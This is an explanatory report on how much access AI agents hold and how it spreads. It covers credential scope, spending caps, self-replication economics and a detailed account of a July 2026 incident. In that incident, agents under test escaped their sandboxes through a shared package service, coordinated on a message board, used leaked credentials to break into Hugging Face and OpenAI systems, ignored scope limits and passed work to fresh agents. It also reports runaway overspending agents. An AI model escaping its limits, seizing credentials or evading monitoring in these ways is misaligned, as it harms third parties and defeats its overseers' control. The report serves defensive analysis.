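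Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, so encrypting stored secrets would not have protected the signing key. trackr.live instead recommends keeping the key inside a separate service that signs tokens on request. That service must check each token's identity, audience and lifetime, or an intruder could ask it to sign anything. Calling the service for each new token adds delay, and no program can get a token while the service is down.

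In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, began deleting Yue's emails in bulk, although Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Separate read and write rights would have helped, because a mailbox token without permission to delete would have blocked the deletions whatever the agent did. But Yue would then have had to delete unwanted emails by hand or approve a second token for deleting them.

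Read access can also be dangerous. Delinea divides the agents' route through Hugging Face into twelve steps and classes ten as reading credentials. Operators who follow Jarmak's suggestion to give agents broad read access therefore first need to move secrets to where the agents can't read them.

### A written inventory of each agent's authority

An operator cannot narrow permissions it does not know about. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard record of each agent's tools, the scope of its credentials, the actions that need approval and the agents it can delegate to. Software can compare two versions of the record and flag an agent that has gained new powers.

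Dutta and Moharir tried the format on 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which marks them for closer review but does not mean they are unsafe. The researchers then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and the software identified every one.

That test used changes someone had already entered in the record, so it did not check whether the record matched what an agent could really do. A forgotten password in a settings file would appear only if someone knew to list it, and the format allows fields marked "unknown". *Agentic Explainability at Scale* recommends filling in such records automatically from the platforms that run the agents, which would reduce the work and keep the records more current. It also recommends maps of which agents connect to which others. Such a map could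 reveal the route from Ben's scheduling agent to Ana's patient records.

### Credentials that nobody granted

Even a complete list of the permissions granted to an agent can understate what it can reach, because agents sometimes find credentials that nobody gave them. Delinea reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. They had read-only access to the other two, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

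Agents also gained access inside OpenAI. In a separate run, one used leftover signing-key material to create a new administrator credential, according to Akeyless, another company that sells credential security. Willison describes agents exploiting service accounts with excessive permissions before they reached Hugging Face.

Because of these cases, the total scope of an agent's granted credentials is only a minimum estimate of what it can reach. The operator can improve the estimate by searching for every secret the agent could read, including those in files, environment variables and the accounts of connected agents. This search takes more work than reading a list of permissions, but it covers systems the operator controls.

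Passwords that other organisations have leaked are harder to count. Limits on network access reduce the risk that agents will find one, but on the open internet a larger fleet is more likely to do so, as in the earlier example of the forgotten server. The July intrusion involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Redwood Research, which investigated it with METR. Akeyless reports that some of them searched for Hugging Face credentials and that one found a working set on the public web.

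The owner of an exposed credential can make it less useful by restricting where it works. If Hugging Face's services had accepted a machine's credentials only from that machine, the agents could not have used copies of them on outside servers. This restriction would not stop an agent already running on the machine, and it takes extra work to maintain when programs move between machines or networks.

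## Compute budgets and money

An agent with permission to spend money can enlarge its own fleet. It can start sub-agents, which are further instances that do parts of its task. It can also rent cloud machines, call a paid model or buy a service. A budget can therefore change $N$, the number of instances in the damage formula, while the other kinds of access mostly change how much damage each instance can do.

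### How a budget becomes more agents

Suppose a share $a$ of a fleet's $N$ instances may each spend an amount $B$ a day, and running one more instance costs $c$ a day. If the budget holders spend everything on new instances, the fleet can add up to

$$\frac{N \times a \times B}{c}$$

If 1 percent of the instances in a fleet of 100,000 are each allowed to spend $100 a day, those 1,000 instances can spend $100,000 a day in total. If running an instance costs $24 a day, that pays for about 4,200 more instances for as long as the money keeps coming. The $24 figure is based on a dollar an hour, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites as the reported cost of running MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, under certain configurations.

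The harm that the growth adds depends on what the new instances can reach. In the example fleet from the damage model, expected damage was about 1,019 units a month. Another 4,200 text-only instances would add 0.42 units. The same number of instances, each with administrator credentials for a different live system, would add 42,000 units.

The total also depends on whether new instances get their own budgets. If each one receives $100 a day, it can pay for about four more. The first 4,200 could then pay for about 17,000, and those for about 72,000. *Bounded Agents* addresses the same kind of problem with a rule that a sub-agent must inherit its parent's spending.

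A single cap $Q$ on the whole fleet's daily spending removes the problem, because the fleet can then add at most $Q/c$ instances, no matter how many of its members can spend the money.

With a shared cap of $10,000 a day, for example, the fleet can add at most about 417 instances, whether 1,000 agents can spend from the budget or all 100,000 can. The access share for spending then doesn't affect how far the fleet can grow, which is another exception to the claim about access share. But one faulty agent can use up the whole amount and stop the other agents' work, so an operator would normally want a smaller limit for each agent as well.

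Limits on how many sub-agents each agent may start have the same weakness as individual budgets. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 runs four agents in parallel by default, and OpenAI has also tested 16. If every agent may start four sub-agents, three rounds can produce 84 sub-agents without any agent exceeding its limit. Only a limit on the whole task would keep the number down.

Companies have a reason to set that limit high. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* explains that dozens or even thousands of agents can get much more done on one task in a given time, at least up to a point. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026 it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem together.

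### What companies let their agents spend

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figure as $1,500 and puts the 90th percentile in October at $23,000. In mid-August, OpenAI had reported a median of just over $600. These figures show how much the researchers used, and their limits may be higher.

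Much of this spending pays for running several agents in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report puts agent work at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If that figure and the $2,400 describe similar researchers, one agent costs roughly $53 an hour, or about $1,260 for 24 hours.

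At that price, the $100,000 a day in the first example would pay for 79 more instances instead of 4,200. A dollar budget therefore does little to limit the number of agents unless the operator also controls which models they can use. If the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling by 47 percent a quarter, as Stewart reports, the same budget will also pay for almost twice as many instances every three months.

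Few companies spend as much on AI as OpenAI. According to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*, the corporate card provider Ramp found that its median client spends $11 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1 percent average about $7,450. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, which is still enough to run two of the $24-a-day agents around the clock.

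### Agents that overspent

The best-documented case of an agent renting far more computing power than it needed comes from May 2026. An operator gave an agent full access to an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a deadline for scanning DN42, a small hobbyist network. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, then ran its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement. The operator found out a day later from a credit card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

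A costlier case, which involved no attack, came from paid API calls rather than machines. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case, citing a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent that reconciled accounts for a financial-services company came across a corrupted value, its formatting tool failed, and the agent kept retrying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

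Neither agent used the money to start copies of itself, although the DN42 agent's permissions would probably have allowed it to. Both had a task and no effective limit on what they could spend on it.

Some widely reported bills belong in other categories. InfoQ's report also describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for one day after attackers stole its keys and used them to call Claude models. Mint's *When AI costs spiral* repeats a consultant's account to Axios of an unnamed company that spent $500 million on Claude in a month. The company had set no limits on employees, who were running coding agents and other costly workflows. The story rests on that one account, and even if it is true, the employees chose to start the work.

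Financial losses are also a small part of the agent incidents that companies have collected. Cyera, a security vendor, counted 137 cases of real-world damage in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, and deletion of data and code was by far the largest group. The report gives both 10 and 19 as the number of cases of financial harm. A company can also recover more easily from a bill that is refunded than from the loss of a database.

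### Spending caps and cloud quotas

A company can limit an agent's spending in advance or react once the costs appear. The table compares cloud providers' quotas and the controls described by AWS, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* and OpenAI's *Spend limits*.

| Control | What it covers | When it takes effect |
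|---|---|---|
| AWS budget | Costs in an account, with an alert or an optional block on renting more | After the next cost update, usually 8 to 12 hours after the last |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | Sooner than the billing reports, but not immediately |
| Gemini API project cap | One project's calls to Google's models, per month | After about 10 minutes |
| OpenAI hard limit | One project's or organisation's paid calls, per month | Almost at once, with slight overspending possible |
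| Cloud quota | How much of a resource an account may use | Before the provider grants the request |

An agent can keep spending until a cap takes effect, so it can overspend by as much as its rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The accounting agent was spending at least $830 a minute. If it had continued at that rate, a 10-minute delay would have let it overspend by about $8,300, and a 12-hour delay by about $600,000. The DN42 agent spent about $4.50 a minute, so it would have overspent by only about $45 in 10 minutes.

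However, a cap like Google Cloud's would not have stopped the DN42 bill even if it had taken effect immediately, because it does not cover rented virtual machines. It covers four services, including Gemini and a service for running programs on demand. It pauses only new use, so storage and machines that are already running keep adding charges. An agent whose credential includes the right billing permissions could also lift its own cap. The cap would then not take effect again that month unless the amount was raised.

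Controls on renting machines act sooner than controls based on billing. AWS takes minutes to log a request to start a machine, but the cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts on large rentals and a policy that stops the agent's account from starting expensive types of machine. That policy would have blocked the DN42 agent's request for 48-processor machines, but the agent could still have started many small ones unless a quota limited the total.

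A quota protects an operator only if it stays fixed. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* advises companies that manage other firms' cloud accounts to review automated requests for higher quotas. Providers also raise some limits themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, woke up to a bill of more than $18,000 after an attacker found a forgotten service. Davies had a budget of about $7, but it only sent alerts. The account also had a $2,000 limit, which Google automatically raised to at least $20,000 when spending passed $1,000. Google has since waived the charge.

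Prepaid credit avoids that risk if the account does not refill itself. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists prepaid credit separately from the limits OpenAI assigns and the limits customers set, and any of the three can stop requests. Businesses prefer a monthly bill, probably because prepaid credit can run out in the middle of a task.

### Whether agents could pay for themselves

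A fixed sum can make a fleet larger only for a while. At $24 per instance-day, $100,000 pays for about 4,200 instances for a day or 139 for a month. A fleet can keep growing without new money from its operator only if each instance brings in more than it costs.

Suppose an instance earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, and a copy costs $60 to set up. The surplus of $6 a day pays for a copy every ten days, so the fleet doubles every ten days. If the instance earns only $20 a day, it loses $4 a day, and a gift of $1,000 keeps it running for 250 days without growth. Earnings would probably fall as the copies competed to sell the same work.

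In July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, set out a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it as an agent making money through freelance work or cybercrime, using the money to obtain computing power, and making copies of itself. METR's early tests covered parts of this process, such as setting up an open model on a rented server and writing a script that restarts an agent whenever its machine restarts.

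Qu and colleagues turn the idea into two conditions. The first is that expected revenue covers all running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs on the right cover running the model, using outside tools, renting machines, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. An agent that meets this condition still depends on its host, which can shut it down however much money it has. The second condition is therefore that the agent's copies start up faster than people can take them down, or $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$.

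There is little evidence on the first condition. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 a day that a cheap instance costs. However, they give no costs for the agent, and a week is a short trial. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the agent Manus completed 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard.

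That 2.5 percent is probably out of date. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. But finishing a task is different from making a profit on it, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents that needed energy to keep operating began producing and trading resources without being instructed to. This suggests that agents would try to support themselves under such pressure, but a simulated market cannot show that real customers would pay them enough.

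Agents also need to be able to receive and spend money. They have no legal identity, which makes it hard for them to open bank accounts or pass a cloud provider's checks. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a cryptographic key, and some services that sell access to models or servers accept cryptocurrency. Payment systems built for software also make transactions easier. With x402, a website can respond to an agent's request with a price, and the agent's software pays and repeats the request. Google's AP2 lets a user sign a statement beforehand that specifies what an agent may buy. Qu and colleagues cite both as ways to pay without a person's involvement.

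Identity checks restrict an agent less when its operator has already passed them. The DN42 agent never had to prove who it was, because it rented machines through its operator's account. Checks also vary between services, so the Claude agent that published a malicious package was able to get an email account without a phone number.

If self-supporting agents appear, their developers may still be able to stop them for a time. Copies that share one wallet depend on whoever controls it, and the developer can withdraw the money. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets, or a variant in which copies pay part of their surplus to the developer, to appear before fully independent ones, because both let the developer profit. Nobody else can use this control to stop the agents if the developer wants them to continue.

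Agents inside an AI company do not need to earn money, because the company already pays for the computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's approval. Agents could have this motive without wanting to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces it to training that rewards models for solving a task by any means they can find, and more computing power helps with most tasks.

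An agent that breaks into other people's machines also avoids the first condition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can already break into machines and copy themselves onto them, although an agent acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers. For an agent that spreads this way, how quickly defenders find and remove copies matters more than the price of a server.

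### One cap and many small accounts

Computing power is in some ways the easiest kind of access to control. A provider has to measure use to charge for it, and the costs of thousands of agents can be added into one total. Credentials can't be totaled this way, because one password may open only a test server while another opens a whole company's systems. A shared spending cap also works without anyone knowing why an agent is spending, so it would limit confused and malicious agents equally.

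Spending caps are limited because each one covers only the accounts it was set for. OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google all released new or restored spending controls between June and August 2026, according to *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), but each control covers only its own vendor's billing. Some controls limit spending per run, which does not restrict the number of runs, and others limit the monthly total. Baker works for a company that sells software for tracking such costs, but the vendors' documentation supports the point. For instance, a single Google Cloud cap cannot cover two projects, or even two services in one project.

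Suppose a fleet can use 500 accounts, each with a limit of $20 a day. Together they provide $10,000 a day, enough for the same 417 instances as the large shared cap, but no single provider sees more than a trivial amount. If the operator owns the accounts, it can add up the bills and set a lower limit on each. If agents opened the accounts themselves or found other people's keys, the operator may not know the accounts exist.

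The known cases are much smaller than this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents entered four outside accounts. But stolen keys can be worth thousands of dollars a day, as the agency's $14,000 bill shows, so a few valuable keys could replace hundreds of small accounts.

A spending cap is therefore strong protection against an agent that only has its operator's money, such as the DN42 agent or the accounting agent. It is much weaker against an agent that can search the internet for keys and use them. To limit the growth of that agent's fleet, the operator has to restrict its network access and keep credentials out of its reach, because the agent may be spending from a stranger's account, which the operator's cap doesn't cover.

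## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not given any of them internet access. It is the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI has found, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Investigators have worked out what the agents could reach, roughly how many took part and when they stopped, so we can use the intrusion to test the claim about access share.

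OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the findings of METR and Redwood Research. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report and withheld the exact number of agents it had launched.

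### What OpenAI granted and what the agents reached

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software flaw that the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden data. Like AISI, OpenAI had turned off the misuse filters for its test.

Each agent worked in its own container, which OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI gave agents network access only to an internal package service, from which they could install software. The table compares what OpenAI granted with what the agents used.

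| Kind of access | Granted in July | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The internal package service | The open internet, and a message board that about 1,200 agents used |
| Code execution | Commands in the agent's own container | Commands on 41 Hugging Face production workers, in a container that another company's customer had rented, and on OpenAI's own servers |
| Credentials | None for outside services | 14 Hugging Face user credentials found on the web, then credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems |
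| Computing power | A separate budget for each agent, in some cases far larger than customers get | Work pooled across separate runs |

The production workers are servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. The agents also gained full control of at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed a further change, but nobody merged that proposal and it never reached Hugging Face's live software.

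Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600.

Agents later broke into OpenAI's research systems as well. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

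### Two months of warnings

The intrusion lasted about three days, but agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May. Times in the table are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents in the package service | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
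| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | No known response that day |
| 27 June | Continued to use the service to communicate and to move through the network | Investigated a security alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
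| 8 July | Regained internet access at 00:06, a day after evaluations resumed | Did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Lost access as staff closed accounts and shut down programs | Linked the activity to Hugging Face and took what it calls its initial containment measures |

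On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion began, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand why the message board mattered, so they treated the matter as a compromised service and allowed testing to resume after repairing it.

OpenAI learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face about a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

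Agents had had outside access for eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and much of the damage to its own systems happened in between. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI has since worked on a faster way to halt runs.

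The Hugging Face intrusion had ended by then, for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's monitoring. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents whose keys no longer worked waited or told the others, which suggests that withdrawing credentials was effective even while the agents were still running.

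### An internet share of zero

None of these agents had been granted internet access, but they got past the network boundary and reached the open internet. An operator who counted only granted access in the damage formula would have put all of them in the class for sandboxed code, which had a maximum damage of 10 units per instance in the example fleet.

Any agent that could use the package service could probably have taken the same route out, so the share of agents that could reach the internet may have been close to 100 percent, even though most never looked for a way out. The claim about access share fails this test if it refers to formal permissions, which don't explain the damage. It does better if it refers to what agents could actually reach, but that figure is much harder to obtain because it depended on a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

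OpenAI could tell that the true share was above zero without knowing about the flaw. Its staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and in early July its responders found that agents had gained administrator rights and taken over the package service. The responders fixed the route the agents had used to gain those rights, but other routes could still have existed, and agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. An operator that finds one agent outside its limits therefore has reason to raise its estimate for every agent in the same environment.

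### One service behind many sandboxes

A shared package service connected thousands of sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Each agent had its own container, which should have limited an incident to one agent at a time, but all the containers used this service, which does not keep its users' activity apart. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could see traces of one another's downloads, and that they could leave messages with only the minimal permission needed to install software.

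In May and June, many of OpenAI's research jobs also shared a credential for the service. Agents used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they used it to gain administrator rights. After the outage, OpenAI removed this credential from new jobs, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July because they all still shared the service. Giving each agent a separate credential would have made its activity easier to trace, but it would not have isolated the agents from one another.

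A shared service also gives the operator one place to intervene. When OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, it cut off every agent that depended on it, and the rebuild erased the messages stored there. OpenAI did not need to know which agents had misbehaved to do this. The benefit lasted only until OpenAI replaced the service with a similar one.

Leftover files can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access with signing-key material that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left in the package service. Ending the earlier runs had not withdrawn the access those agents had gained. To do that, OpenAI would also have had to delete what they left behind and replace the keys.

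### How many of the agents took part

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check how much activity their transcripts covered, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity, so both counts are probably close to the true numbers. The number of agents launched is much less certain because it is reported as "tens of thousands", which could mean anything from 20,000 to just under 100,000.

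| Agents launched | On the message board (1,200) | In the intrusion (700) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Message-board participants therefore made up roughly 1 to 6 percent of the agents launched. This supports part of the claim, since a small minority caused a very large incident and the number of agents launched would have predicted the damage poorly.

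However, in the damage formula, the 1 to 6 percent is closer to $m$, the chance that an agent acts harmfully. It isn't the share of agents with dangerous access, because nearly every agent had that access through the package service. The participants differed in that they looked for a way around their limits and found the message board. The percentage is more than 100 times the 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier examples. Like AISI's figure, and for the same reasons, it is probably far too high for ordinary work.

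The agents' failures also look correlated. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack on Hugging Face took off joined in. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This split does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer, because that would require knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

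Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did, and few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

### Why the number of agents still mattered

One agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private information. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the method, and the share of message-board agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. That afternoon, a different agent became the first to run commands on a Hugging Face server, and others then did the same.

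This fits the earlier argument about shared search in a large fleet. Agents also made some discoveries more than once. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so OpenAI would still have had one to deal with if the other had failed.

The agents could also continue each other's work. The one that started the main message board had a limited budget, so it sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more budget left. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their runs tried risky experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and posted the results for the rest. The project could therefore continue past the limit on any single run.

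Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They say they would need further experiments to know how hard those results were. Nobody has repeated the evaluation with, say, 100 agents. One agent made the first two discoveries about Hugging Face, so a much smaller fleet might have succeeded if it had happened to include an equally successful agent.

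More agents also caused more confusion. Some duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to pause or overwrote files that others were using. Their traffic had crashed the package service on 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate. A smaller fleet might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The incident shows that the number of agents matters as well as their access. The number helped determine how quickly one of them found a way in, and the shared package service then let hundreds of agents use it. If the sandboxes had been fully separate, an agent that found a way in could still have done serious damage, but it could not have passed its discoveries to the others through the package service.

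### Impossible tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

Access does not explain why the agents tried to leave their sandboxes. Many had a task they could not complete as instructed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

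Not every agent with an impossible task joined the message board. About 1,200 agents were on the board, but at least 4,400 had an unsolved task if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Some budgets were large enough for an agent to run for days. Smaller budgets would have given agents less time to look for a way out, but would also have made the test a worse measure of what the models could do.

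Training had probably made the problem worse. During one training run used to produce the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and were sometimes rewarded for it. Some of the model's training also took place while the earlier message board and internet access existed. The July rebuild deleted the old messages but could not undo what the model had learned.

The agents worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours of finding one another, but they continued long afterward. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check this. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

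It is unclear how much the instructions contributed. Wijk and colleagues report that each task included an instruction to use only the specified flaw and a warning that the agent would fail if it used another method. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot check what the agent was told about the internet.

The evaluation also lacked the safeguards that surround OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within its limits. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI found that this reviewing model would have flagged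 most of the dangerous actions in the cases it tested.

A 100-fold drop is a strong argument against looking at access alone, because it lowers $m$ without removing any permissions. Applied crudely to the 700 agents in the intrusion, it would leave about seven. Seven agents with little to build on might never have reached Hugging Face, but they could also have been enough, since individual agents made the main discoveries. The experiments also did not test whether the drop persists when agents can read messages from others that have already broken the rules.

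OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. That combination may be rare, and the July intrusion was unusually large, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that attempts to get around a blocked connection were not unusual. It includes forbidden internet access in May, June and July. On 8 May, during an ordinary training run, an agent could not open the online files its spreadsheet task referred to because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get around the block and failed.

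### OpenAI's changes to network access and isolation

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and stopped all outbound connections from the research containers. It soon removed the package service from that environment altogether. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the activity. Its longer-term changes, some of which were still in progress when it published its report in August, assume that an agent may break into any single machine or service:

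- Research clusters may contact only a tightly controlled list of destinations. OpenAI is also closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links.
- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet either directly or through another system. They can use a service that supplies stored web content if a particular task needs it. Other research jobs need case-by-case approval to use this service, including for live pages.
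- Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
- High-risk and untrusted code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network restrictions around the sandbox and an independent layer around the whole cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
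- OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly and check that the limits hold.

These measures aim to reduce what each agent can reach and to keep one agent's success from helping the others, without restricting the number of agents. They address the two weaknesses that did the most to spread the damage. The second layer of network restrictions is especially useful because an agent that defeats its sandbox would still have to defeat a control on a separate machine.

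The stored-web service is the part of the plan that most needs testing. In May, agents used an earlier OpenAI service of this type, called WebCache, to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small web application there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but it is another case of agents acting on the web through a service meant for reading it. Any service shared by many sandboxes can also recreate the problem the package service caused.

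OpenAI is also adding monitoring. Before the incident, it used other models to check the written reasoning of many agents, but not in these evaluations. It now requires such checks in all training and evaluation runs that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the run to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, provided the system had rated it that severe.

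According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident to recognise the kind of behaviour seen in it. OpenAI would also have had to act on the alert, and it had already received one in June.

The restrictions have slowed OpenAI's research. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Some research jobs were slowly resuming under the new controls, but others could not restart until engineers had upgraded their environments.

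## How much access deployed agents hold, and why it is widening

The restrictions OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face intrusion cover its own research systems. Companies and individuals who use agents each decide what those agents can access, and no one sees all of those decisions. The best public evidence comes from two studies published in early 2026, which measured the tools developers install for agents and the actions agents take.

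### The tools developers install

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools for actions such as reading a calendar, sending an email or clicking a button on a web page. Developers publish thousands of these servers openly, so researchers can see what kinds of access people are building.

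Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined servers published between November 2024, when the standard came out, and February 2026. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers that did not clearly list their tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model classified each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data) or action (changing something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance). Human experts also classified samples of the tools and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

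To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software packages.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
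| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting share of action tools as 24 percent. It reports that the number of payment servers rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

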